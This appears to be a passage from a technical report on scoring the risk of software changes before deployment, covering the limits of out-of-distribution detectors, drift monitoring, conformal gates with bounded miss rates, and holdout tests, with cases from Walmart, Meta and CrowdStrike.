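The fine-tuned network detected other domains fairly well, but 0.911 is a poor result for telling tissue slides from handwritten digits. The separate network did that almost perfectly but was worse at detecting missing classes, because it lacked the fine detail needed. Using the two networks in sequence kept most of both strengths. With another detector on slides of colon tissue, adding the separate network cut one kind of error from 61 to 0.7 per cent, with the other kind held at 5 per cent.

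A company could try the same thing by saving a copy of its language model before fine-tuning it on incidents, then using that copy to measure how unfamiliar a change is.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) show in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that avoiding labels isn't a general solution. A detector trained without labels has to learn from a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of the same picture. If that task doesn't require any of the features that determine the label, the detector's representation contains no information about labels, so it can't detect a new one. In their example, the representation of a detector meant to flag new facial expressions depended little on eyebrows or mouths.

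An autoencoder that learns to rebuild the text of changes could fail in the same way. It needs to learn syntax and common names, but changing a time limit from 300 seconds to 30 removes only one character, so it barely affects how accurately the model rebuilds the text.

### Distance and confidence as stand-ins

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. Detectors are meant to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Distance methods instead measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, and confidence methods measure whether the model's label prediction is uncertain. Both are often true of unfamiliar inputs, but neither has to be.

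For distance methods, they separated the error that no such method can remove from the rest. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and three sets of unfamiliar images. For each combination of network and image set, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They treat this AUROC as an upper bound for distance methods and its shortfall from 1 as the error that can't be removed. Strictly, the bound covers only linear rules, and Mahalanobis distance isn't linear. The dogs that a classifier placed among the cats are an example of this kind of error. The software equivalent is a dangerous time-limit edit that the risk model represents like a harmless edit to an error message.

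The other error arises even when the features record what is new, because a distance also includes all the features unrelated to it. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and edits to the new cache differ from familiar edits by 3 in just one of them. A distance based on that number alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 would give an AUROC of only about 0.56, because random variation in the other 999 obscures the difference.

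Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the unfamiliar images to choose which feature directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the gain did not transfer between sets of unfamiliar images; in one network, the 32 directions that helped with one set made detection worse on the other two. Similarly, tuning a company's detector on past surprises with caches might make it worse at detecting a new kind of configuration rule.

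Confidence methods fail because a model's confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model that must choose a single label can have low confidence even though the photographs are familiar. When the familiar group contained only such photographs, confidence methods distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of around 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 larger networks, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

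The same thing happened with text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96 per cent of familiar pairs. With the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95 per cent of pairs from a different collection, based on image captions. (The possible answers there are the same, so its confidence may often have been justified.)

A deployment risk model may give uncertain scores to familiar edits, such as those to a fragile scheduling file, because some of them do fail. It may also confidently score a one-line edit to a reliable service as harmless, even though that edit might switch on code that has never run.

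### Ensembles, larger models and sample outliers

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies.

The members of an ensemble agree more as they train on more familiar data. With unlimited familiar data, they might stop disagreeing altogether, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a test with three classes of image, detection got worse as the training set grew. Similarly, training on another million edits to the central database could make an ensemble's members agree more on cache edits.

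This argument has an exception, because more data reduces uncertainty only about questions the data bears on. A Bayesian regression, for example, keeps a range of possible weights for each feature instead of a single weight. If it had been trained on CrowdStrike's early detection rules, its range for "has a specific pattern in field 21" would have stayed as wide as at the start, because that feature was always 0. Its prediction for the July rule would have been properly uncertain, but only if someone had thought to include the feature.

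Larger models help. With thresholds that again accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, confidence methods accepted about 84 per cent of the hardest set of unfamiliar images with the smallest network and about 48 per cent with the largest. Even with the largest network, the linear classifier trained on both groups fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. That network dates from 2023, and newer ones may do better. A larger language model should also distinguish a cache from a database better, but its size gives it no information beyond the text of a change.

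Another remedy is outlier exposure, which adds examples of outliers to the training data and trains the model to give every label the same probability on them. It improved detection of most new classes of image, though not of handwritten digits, which were very unlike the added outliers. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. A risk model has only two labels, so outlier exposure would train it to score every added outlier at 50 per cent. Harmless changes that resembled these outliers would get very high scores too.

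A model can instead have an extra label for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which were closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. Similarly, a detector trained on policy entries with blank fields might catch the next such entry but miss a firewall tool's first use on a new type of rule.

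Density models don't depend on labels, but they estimate only p_train(x), while the best possible detector also uses p_new(x), the density of unfamiliar changes. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves, which could stand for the sizes of changes. Suppose familiar changes have an average size of 0 on a standardised scale and unfamiliar ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar changes flags both unusually small and unusually large changes, and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below any real change, flags only the large ones and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible.

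The same conflict appeared in real image features, where detection improved as researchers deliberately made a density model fit worse. Density also depends on the units, so switching from lines changed to the logarithm of lines changed can alter which of two changes counts as more unusual.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where an unfamiliar input usually shows a new kind of object. Li and colleagues conclude that methods built on a classifier's features or confidence are fundamentally unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their results establish that such methods can fail badly on inputs that are plainly new to a person, but not how often they would fail on software changes.

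### What detectors can still catch

Training a detector on unfamiliar examples helps when later unfamiliar inputs resemble them. The cups and skyscrapers helped in recognising bottles, and the code detector COOD+ did well on the four kinds of unfamiliar input it had trained on. A company can find many such examples in its records, including the first change to each service and the first use of each library. A detector could learn from these how first changes usually look, but the next one might be new in a different way.

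Much visible novelty is also easy to catch without any examples of it. For tables of measurements, the clearest evidence comes from intensive-care records. In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues excluded from the training data groups of patients defined by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, then tested whether detectors would flag them. Only newborns stood out, and they also differed from the remaining patients in the largest share of measurements.

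Three years later, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran similar tests with many more methods. For each test, the table gives the highest AUROC that any detector achieved with any network:

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eICU records | MIMIC-IV records | 1.000 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnic groups | 0.611 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 0.517 |
| MIMIC-IV records | eICU records | 0.998 |
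| MIMIC-IV, first treated in the cardiovascular unit | MIMIC-IV, first treated in other units | 0.797 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 0.570 |

These figures make the detectors look better than they would be in use, because nobody could know in advance which would do best. The normalising flow that scored a perfect 1.000 in the first test scored 0.318 on the care units, so it usually rated unfamiliar patients as more ordinary than familiar ones. If a company chose a detector because it recognised changes written in a new programming language, that detector could fail in the same way on subtler changes.

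The researchers note that the weak results may partly reflect real overlap between the groups. A patient of 69 may have similar measurements to one of 71, and missing that difference could be harmless. To test a change that was certainly real, they also multiplied a single measurement by 10. The best detector scored 0.844 on eICU and 0.784 on MIMIC-IV, still well short of perfect.

An incomplete detector can be useful if people don't assume that every change it passes is familiar. In the invented example of Meta's lower-scoring half, 500 of about 90,500 changes were unfamiliar, or 0.55 per cent. If a detector catches half of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, 250 unfamiliar changes remain among about 85,750 that pass, or 0.29 per cent. Passing the detector nearly halves the chance that a change is unfamiliar, but the unfamiliar changes that remain are the ones that look most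 ordinary. Removing another check because the detector found nothing could cancel the benefit.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Detectors also make the opposite error and flag changes that are new in ways that don't matter. Suppose the company behind an AI coding agent changes the template for the agent's commit messages. Every change the agent then submits differs from past changes, but none is more likely to cause an outage. A new code formatter or a renamed folder could have the same effect.

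The intensive-care tests contained both errors. The two collections that Ulmer and colleagues used barely overlapped in their measurements, so an ideal detector trained on one would have flagged nearly every patient from the other. But models trained on either collection predicted deaths well in the other, so almost all those flags would have been false alarms in practice. Detectors also did little better than guessing at recognising emergency admissions, even though models predicted deaths less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients overall.

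Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured novelty and error separately. They trained networks to diagnose skin photographs without rulers in them and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these marks. The marks had no medical meaning, although they sometimes changed a network's diagnosis. The table gives the range of AUROC over two networks and both kinds of image:

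| Detector | Finding images with new marks | Finding wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum class probability | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The method that was better at finding new marks was worse at finding mistakes. Applying both in sequence rejected more images, but the diagnoses for the remaining images were more accurate, and fewer of those images had marks. Adding the confidence method to a risk score would help little, because it would only repeat the score.

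Harmless novelty is a problem for almost every detector in tables with many entities, such as sellers or patients. Wu and colleagues kept the reference data fixed and compared ordinary rows from known and new entities. Of 14 detectors, 13 rated the new entities' rows as more unfamiliar, which made rows from a truly new class harder to pick out and lowered AUROC by up to 20 percentage points. CCD corrects for much of this, but when they held one kind of error at 5 per cent, the other still averaged 50 per cent. Its average AUROC also fell from 0.818 to 0.689 when they used the second-smallest suitable class in each table, instead of the smallest, as the new class.

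Making a detector more tolerant of harmless novelty can cause it to miss unfamiliar changes again. One of CCD's three distances uses only the combinations of columns that help to separate the known classes. For deployments, such a distance might leave out a new service's name and folder, so the service's first routine changes would raise fewer alarms. But Wu and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that this distance does no better than guessing when a new class differs only in the columns it leaves out. For CrowdStrike, Field 21 would have been one of those columns, since it had never helped to predict anything. CCD therefore also uses a distance over all the columns, which causes some false alarms about new entities.

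## Monitoring for harmful shift and declining to score

Detectors judge changes one at a time and will miss some unfamiliar ones, so a company can add safeguards that don't depend on recognising each new change. It can monitor recent changes in batches for signs that the score no longer suits them. It can also have the system abstain, sending a change to a person instead of acting on its score, under a rule that limits how many harmful changes get through.

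### Comparing recent changes with older ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature, such as the number of files. For every value v, it compares the share of old changes with at most v files, F_old(v), with the share of new ones, F_new(v), and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

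With n old changes and m new ones, a test that allows 5 per cent false alarms raises an alarm when

D > 1.36 √((n + m) / (n · m))

If each set contains 60,000 changes, this limit is 0.8 percentage points. Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely, so a common correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. For a dozen features, this raises the limit to 1.0 percentage point.

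Other tests use all the features together. One trains a classifier to tell old changes from new ones and checks whether it beats guessing, much as Horikawa and colleagues did with commits by agents and people. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such methods on images that they had altered with noise, rotations and other changes. Separate tests on single features did about as well as a joint test. The best method overall ran its tests on the output probabilities of an existing classifier. These are the shares of simulated shifts that it detected:

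| Share of new images altered | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The equivalent for deployments would be to compare the distribution of risk scores from week to week. This takes little compute, but unfamiliar changes that get ordinary low scores would hardly affect the distribution. Rabanser and colleagues found that even 10,000 images often weren't enough to detect a shift when only a tenth of them were unusual, and they suggest that detectors for single inputs may suit that case better.

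Two-sample tests also flag harmless differences. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they detected a shift between the official training and test images. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right, which made no practical difference to the model. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues used a separate classifier to find the new images least like the old ones, then compared the model's predictions for those images with the true labels. This check is hard to apply to deployments, because their labels depend on what happens after release.

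### Comparing how the model uses its features

Another approach is to monitor how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) measures these contributions with Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. It then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the contributions for old data from those for new data. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the model is using its features the same way as before.

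Testing how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions can reveal shifts that tests on single features miss. In one experiment, two features kept their individual distributions while the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the features detected no shift, but tests on their contributions gave very strong evidence of a difference. Deployment data would shift in a similar way if large changes had been no more likely than others to affect critical services, and then became more likely to.

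The method ignores features that the model doesn't use, so a renamed folder need not cause an alarm. But this is a serious weakness for unfamiliar changes. In a regression trained on CrowdStrike's early rules, the feature "has a specific pattern in field 21" has a coefficient of 0, so it would contribute 0 for the July rule as well. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not overcome earlier proofs that it is impossible in general to predict a model's decline or detect unfamiliar data.

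### Testing how easily a model can change its answers

Disagreement methods are designed to detect only the shifts that damage predictions. They train a model to contradict its own earlier answers on new data while staying correct on known data. If this is unusually easy, the known data probably provides little information about the new cases.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, published a method of this kind, CALD. It works with tabular foundation models, which take a table of past cases and outcomes as part of their input and so need no training of their own on a company's data. The steps are:

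1. Set aside some past cases with known outcomes, called the anchor set.
2. Take a batch of 128 new cases and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Fine-tune the last layers of the model for 50 steps. Reward it for predicting the anchor outcomes correctly and for giving the new cases any answer except the recorded one.
4. Measure the model's remaining loss on the anchor set, λ, and restore the original model.
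5. Do the same with 50 batches of familiar cases, in advance, to find out which values of λ are normal.
6. Raise an alarm if λ for the new batch falls below the lowest 5 per cent of the normal values.

Familiar cases have representations similar to those of the anchor cases, so changing the model's answers for one group also changes its answers for the other, and λ stays high. If the new cases have very different representations, the model can change its answers for them with little effect on its answers for the anchor cases, and λ falls.

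With α as the chosen level and K as the number of familiar batches, the chance of a false alarm on a familiar batch is at most

α + 1/(K + 1) = 0.05 + 1/51 = 7.0 per cent

The bound holds only if engineers fix every setting in advance. In four kinds of stress test with fixed settings, false alarms averaged 6.4 to 6.8 per cent. The bound doesn't cover the main comparison, because the researchers chose a learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift they wanted to detect.

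That comparison covered 14 datasets and 15 other methods. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which split the datasets into seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. Averaging the published results over each group gives:

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CALD with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |
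| CALD with the model TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance, but it only modestly outperformed maximum class probability, one of the simplest methods. It also raised an alarm on every harmless batch from two of the datasets.

The theory behind CALD covers only severe shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that λ will be lower on average if the new cases' representations are almost unrelated to those of the anchor cases. They checked this condition on ten datasets, and it did not hold on any of them. They also measured the interference between the two training goals directly and found it, as expected, on nine of the ten. The mechanism therefore seems real, but the evidence for moderate shifts is purely experimental.

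Some shifts are undetectable by any monitor that works without outcomes. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the outcomes but left the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. Google's policy entry is an example of this kind of shift, because new code made the entry dangerous without changing its features.

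Applying CALD to deployments would also require a different definition of harm. At Meta's 2023 base rate, a model that labels every change safe is 99.83 per cent accurate. If incidents tripled, its accuracy would fall only to 99.49 per cent, so the shift would count as harmless under the 4.8-point rule.

### Why a batch test misses a single change

In a batch of 60,000, one change can alter D by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the alarm limit is 0.8 points. Even 300 unfamiliar changes, half a per cent of the batch, could not cross the limit unless random variation also raised D. Smaller batches don't solve the problem. When 128 new changes are compared with 60,000 old ones, each new change can alter D by at most 0.8 points, but the limit rises to 12 points. Rabanser and colleagues write that their tests cannot determine whether any particular input is unfamiliar.

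Batch tests can also be too slow. Google's systems copied the faulty policy entry around the world within seconds, long before even an hourly batch would have been complete. Batch tests are more useful for broad changes, such as dozens of teams moving to the new cache over a few months. An alarm could then prompt the company to retrain the model or have people review more changes.

Incident labels would be better evidence than any of these tests because they show directly whether the score is failing, but waiting for them means waiting for outages. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before a prediction takes effect from monitoring after the outcome is known, and notes that accuracy is often impossible to calculate at the earlier stage.

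Outages are also too rare for quick conclusions. Meta's test period had 305 incidents in about 13 weeks, or 23 a week. If the 10 per cent gate catches 42 per cent of incidents on average, the weekly figure would vary by chance between roughly 22 and 62 per cent, so a real decline in the catch rate could go unnoticed for months. A new kind of change might cause less than one incident a week, and its first harmful label comes from an outage that the company wanted to prevent. That label can also come late, since the Microsoft release ran for more than three months before it failed.

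### A gate with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction uses past scores to give a guarantee about future ones. Suppose a company has the scores of 305 incident-causing changes that the model did not train on, as Meta did after its 2023 test. The company sets the gate at the 30th lowest score. Changes that score below the gate can go ahead automatically. For the rest, the system abstains and a person decides.

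Now a new change arrives that will cause an incident. If it is of the same kind as the 305, its score is equally likely to take any of the 306 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the gate only if it takes one of the lowest 30 places, so

P(below the gate | the change causes an incident) ≤ 30/306 = 9.8 per cent

A gate set at the kth lowest of n scores has a miss rate of at most k/(n + 1). CALD's false-alarm bound follows from the same argument, applied to batches instead of changes.

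The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model. It would hold even with random scores, although the gate would then let only about a tenth of all changes through. A better model lets more harmless changes through at the same miss rate. In Meta's test, the lower half of the ranking contained about 35 incidents, so the 30th lowest incident score lies a little below the middle. With the cutoff there, slightly under half of all changes could go ahead automatically.

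A stricter guarantee needs more incidents. With 305, a company must set the gate at the third lowest incident score to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. It can guarantee a rate below 1/306, or 0.33 per cent, only by sending every change to a person. The 9.8 per cent is an average over all the sets of 305 incidents a company might have collected. For any one set, the true rate could easily be 7 or 13 per cent.

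#### When the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not alter the statistics. Every ordering of the 306 scores is then equally likely. Exchangeability is plausible when the next incident comes from another mistyped address in a configuration file.

A miss rate estimated from past incidents does not hold for a new failure mode. Suppose the login team's cache edits start causing outages, and the model scores these edits like reworded error messages. None of the 305 past incidents involved the cache, so they provide no evidence of how such edits score, and all the edits that cause outages could fall below the gate. If they all do, and the new failure mode accounts for 5 per cent of future incidents, the overall miss rate rises from 9.8 to 14.3 per cent. At 20 per cent of incidents, it reaches 27.8 per cent.

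Exchangeability can also fail without any new technology. The past incidents happened under human review, so a company that uses the gate to skip review changes which faults reach production and cause outages.

#### Weighted versions

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to cases where the mix of inputs has shifted by a known amount. Each past case gets the weight

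w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Each past incident is weighted by how much more common inputs like it are now than they were before, so incidents that resemble today's changes count for more. The new case gets a weight as well. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the formula, which treats the new case's own score as if it were the worst possible, so the deployment gate always counts that case's weight towards the permitted misses.

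Suppose each of the 305 past incidents has a weight of 1 and the company still allows 9.8 per cent:

| Weight of the new change | Position of the gate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30th lowest past incident |
| 10 | 21st lowest |
| 50 | None, so the change goes to a person |

In the last row, the new change alone makes up 50/355 of the total weight, or 14 per cent. That is more than the limit, so the system abstains whatever the score is. Abstaining would be the right response to a visibly unfamiliar change.

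w(x) is hard to find because it is the likelihood ratio that the best possible detector would use, which nobody knows in advance. A company can estimate it by comparing old changes with recent ones, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes, but only once enough recent changes have arrived. If the features don't capture what is new about those changes, the estimated weight will be close to 1 and the gate will stay where it was.

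Weighting also leaves less data to rely on. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

If 20 of the 305 incidents have a weight of 10 and the others 0.5, the effective sample size is only about 57, so the true miss rate could differ more from the target than it would with equal weights.

Weighted versions also assume that the risk of a change with given features has stayed the same, so they don't correct for concept shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives similar weights for base-rate shift, but this gate doesn't need them because it uses only incident-causing changes, and a pure base-rate shift doesn't alter the distribution of their features.

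*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out another assumption, that the new mix of inputs does not depend on the data used to build the model. Deployment gates can violate this, for instance when engineers write longer test plans because the model has learned to give changes with longer plans lower risk scores. Extensions can handle such feedback, but only if the model's influence on the mix is known.

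#### Adaptive versions

Adaptive versions adjust the gate after each outcome and need no assumption about how the data shifts. A simple rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the rate used to set the current gate. The error eₜ is 1 if the latest incident-causing change fell below the gate and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 9.8 per cent and γ = 0.05, each missed incident lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points and each caught one raises it by 0.5. After three misses in a row, αₜ is below zero and the system sends every change to a person.

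This keeps the average miss rate near the target in the long run if outcomes arrive promptly. It can't protect against the first outages from a new failure mode, because the gate moves in response to them. If outcomes arrive months late, the gate may let many similar changes through in the meantime.

### Drift and uncertainty at Walmart

Walmart was using simpler versions of these ideas by 2021. *Look Before You Leap!* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that scored about 60,000 change requests a week with XGBoost. Its training data contained 600,000 changes, 540 of which had caused a major production issue. Some features came from the requester's answers to questions, including whether anyone had implemented the change before. That question checks directly for novelty, although CrowdStrike's staff could reasonably have answered yes to it in July 2024.

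The team normally retrained the model every month. It also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature and combined the results:

D_final = (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_K D_K) / K

Each w is the importance of a feature in the trained model. If D_final crossed a threshold, the team retrained early and gave recent changes more weight. In a version of the paper for a 2022 conference, Gupta and colleagues list some causes of drift, including staff avoiding risky changes during the October to December holiday season and teams forming or merging. The weighted sum suits gradual drift of this sort, but a feature that never mattered in the past has no importance, so a sudden shift in it would not add to D_final.

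The system also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, sent the most uncertain changes in every batch to experts, and used their feedback to improve the model. It measured uncertainty as mutual information, treating each tree as a member of an ensemble. It is unclear what this measures in a boosted model, because each tree corrects the earlier ones and does not make a complete prediction of its own. The system also did not provide abstention with a guarantee, because it sent experts a set number of changes from each batch, however many were unfamiliar.

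Walmart's comparison of methods includes some rare evidence on whether unusual changes are riskier. Two of the methods looked for unusual changes without using outcomes. The better one caught 53 per cent of the risky changes and flagged 19 per cent of the normal ones, so the changes it flagged as unusual were riskier than average. XGBoost caught 79 per cent and flagged 9 per cent, but at Walmart's base rate, only about one in 130 of the changes it flagged was risky.

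Major issues per 10,000 change requests fell by about 85 per cent between January and July 2021, despite a slight rise in June. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rise to drift and credit early retraining with reversing it, but their evidence is a single monthly fluctuation. The company also reported a 33 per cent fall in the number of major incidents, and the team estimated that about 70 per cent of the resulting savings came from the risk system and the rest from other software changes. There was no comparison group, and the published results don't separate the effect of the drift alarms or the expert feedback from that of the score itself.

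## Testing a score on unfamiliar changes and acting on the result

A company can test how its risk score handles unfamiliar changes without waiting for new kinds of change. It removes one kind from the training data, trains the model on the rest, and then scores the removed changes.

### Holding out a whole kind of change

To hold out its payments service, the company in the login example would take five steps:

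1. Choose a cut-off date and train a model on earlier changes, leaving out every change to payments.
2. Set the gate so that half of the recent changes to other services score below it.
3. Score the payments changes from after the cut-off date.
4. Among those that caused incidents, count how many scored below the gate.
5. Repeat all this with a model that trained on payments changes too, up to the same date.

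The second model gives the result of an ordinary split by time. If it misses 10 per cent of the payments incidents and the first model misses 40 per cent, the difference estimates how much unfamiliarity raises the miss rate. For a fair comparison, the training sets must be the same size, so engineers should remove an equal number of other changes, chosen at random, from the second model's training set.

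The same procedure works for other groups:

| Group held out | What it imitates | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One service | The first changes to a new service | Some changes touch several services |
| One programming language | A team's first project in a new language | Most companies use few languages, so the test can't be repeated often |
| One release mechanism | Configuration changes, for a model trained on code | Some features may not exist for the new mechanism |
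| One cause of incidents | A new failure mode | Harmless changes have no recorded cause |

Holding out a cause of incidents is the closest test of how a score handles new failures that look ordinary. To hold out "time limit set too low", engineers remove the changes that caused such incidents from the training data and keep all the harmless edits to time limits. The data then resembles the record before the first outage of a new kind, when every similar edit has been harmless.

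Information about the held-out group can leak into training and make the test too easy. *SecPI* (2026), a study of models that write secure code, held out whole families of security weakness. It dropped any training problem with a held-out weakness, even if the problem also had a permitted one. The same rule makes sense for outages, which often have several causes. Engineers should calculate features such as "earlier incident in a file" as they would have stood on the service's first day, or the test will include history that a new service lacks. If a language model was trained on the company's code before fine-tuning, as Meta's was, they also have to remove the held-out changes from that earlier training.

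The cut-off date prevents another leak, in which a model learns from changes made after the ones it is predicting. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (2019) reports that several earlier studies allowed this by training on one project and testing on another without regard to dates. The paper calls this "time-travel" and finds that it gives false estimates of performance.

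### How many incidents a test needs

A single service has few incidents, so its catch rate is uncertain. If the payments service had 12 incidents after the cut-off date and the gate caught 6, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 21 to 79 per cent.

Even so, a test this small can detect a complete failure. Meta's best model caught 88.5 per cent of incidents with a gate at the middle of the ranking. A model with that catch rate would catch 8 or fewer of 12 incidents only 4 per cent of the time, whereas a model that ranked changes at random would do so 93 per cent of the time. A moderate decline is much harder to detect. If the catch rate had fallen to 75 per cent, the model would catch 8 or fewer only about a third of the time.

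Scoring the same 12 incidents with both models gives limited evidence about which is better, because only the incidents on which they disagree count. Suppose the ordinary model caught four incidents that the held-out model missed, and the held-out model caught none that the ordinary model missed. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. With six such incidents, it would be one time in 32.

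A better use of scarce incidents is to hold out each service in turn and add up the results, so that every incident gets a score from a model that never trained on its service. With 305 incidents, as in Meta's test, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more because incidents within a service tend to resemble each other. The company should still publish the counts for each service, since the total could look good even if the score failed completely on one of them.

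Most companies have less data than Meta. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk model for the Royal Bank of Canada that trained on 28 measurements per change, the sort of input boosted trees usually take. In five and a half years, the bank had about 183 changes that caused major incidents. The test set contained 35 of these, and the model rated 13 of them low risk. Its catch rate was 63 per cent, far better than the 20 per cent for the questionnaire it would replace, but the confidence interval ran from about 45 to 79 per cent. Dividing the 35 changes by service or cause would leave too few in each group to measure a catch rate usefully.

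### Where such a test could run

Public data is the easiest to start with, because bugs are much more common than outages. Sayedsalehi and colleagues trained DRS-OSS on 106,674 changes from 14 Apache projects, 28,239 of which introduced a bug. They split the data only by time, with the first 80 per cent for training and the last 10 per cent for testing. Holding out one project at a time would leave an average of about 2,000 faulty changes to test on. Even if only a tenth of those came after the cut-off date, 200 would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

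DRS-OSS contains most of the necessary tools. It scores changes on GitHub or through a web page, and includes scripts to prepare data, retrain the model and save its test-set predictions. Someone would have to add the split by project. Computing time is the larger obstacle, since training the standard model takes about two weeks on one 20-gigabyte graphics processor. Training 14 held-out models and 14 matched ones for comparison would take more than a year on that processor. The scripts also accept smaller models such as CodeBERT, which would be a sensible first choice.

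Test results should include raw counts. The published precision, recall and accuracy of DRS-OSS imply that about 19 per cent of the test changes were faulty. If so, the riskiest 5 per cent of changes could contain at most 26 per cent of the faulty ones, but the paper reports 31.5 per cent. The figures may come from two versions of the test, but readers can't confirm this from percentages alone.

Two limits would remain. The Apache data covers bugs of all kinds but doesn't record outages or what caused the bugs, so researchers would have to classify the bugs by cause before they could hold out one cause for testing. Sayedsalehi and colleagues also warn that their base model, Llama, may have been trained on Apache code, in which case leaving a project out of the fine-tuning wouldn't make its code new to the model.

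Nobody appears to have published the full test for deployment incidents. Meta's trial of its score on a second organisation came close, but the two organisations did similar work. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies that held out projects or programmers, but those studies tested how well models summarise or complete code. For security flaws, *VulnLLM-R* reports that a reasoning model trained on Python, C and C++ also worked on Java, while versions without reasoning did not transfer this way.

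In the closest test for faulty changes, *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2015) trained a random forest on each of 11 open-source projects and tested it on each of the others. Averaging their published figures gives an AUROC of 0.78 within a project and 0.67 between projects. The lowest AUROC was 0.38, for a model trained on Bugzilla, a bug tracker, and tested on Maven, a build tool. A score this low means the model tended to rank safe changes in Maven as riskier than faulty ones.

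A model's performance on its own project was almost uncorrelated with its performance on other projects (rank correlation 0.04). Eleven projects are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the result is a reason not to infer one kind of performance from the other.

Kamei and colleagues also found that models trained on pooled data from several other projects did about as well on a new project as models trained on that project. Variety in the training data seems to have helped more than selecting similar projects. However, even the models trained on the project itself lacked six measures of history and experience, which the researchers had removed because a new project wouldn't have them. The tests didn't account for dates, and AUROC doesn't measure the share of faults that fall below a gate. A new project can also fail in familiar ways, so this result gives little evidence about new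 failure modes.

### Using two numbers

Until a company has such results, it can at least keep the risk score separate from the unfamiliarity score that a detector provides. Together they give four cases:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low risk score** | Release with light checks | Treat the risk as unknown: run cheap checks, release slowly, and don't approve automatically yet |
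| **High risk score** | Hold the change or add a reviewer | Do the same, and tell the reviewer that the history is thin |

The most important case is a low risk score on an unfamiliar change. There is little reason to trust that score if the past changes it is based on are poor comparisons. Adding the risk and unfamiliarity scores together would be a mistake, because a very low risk score could cancel out a high unfamiliarity score.

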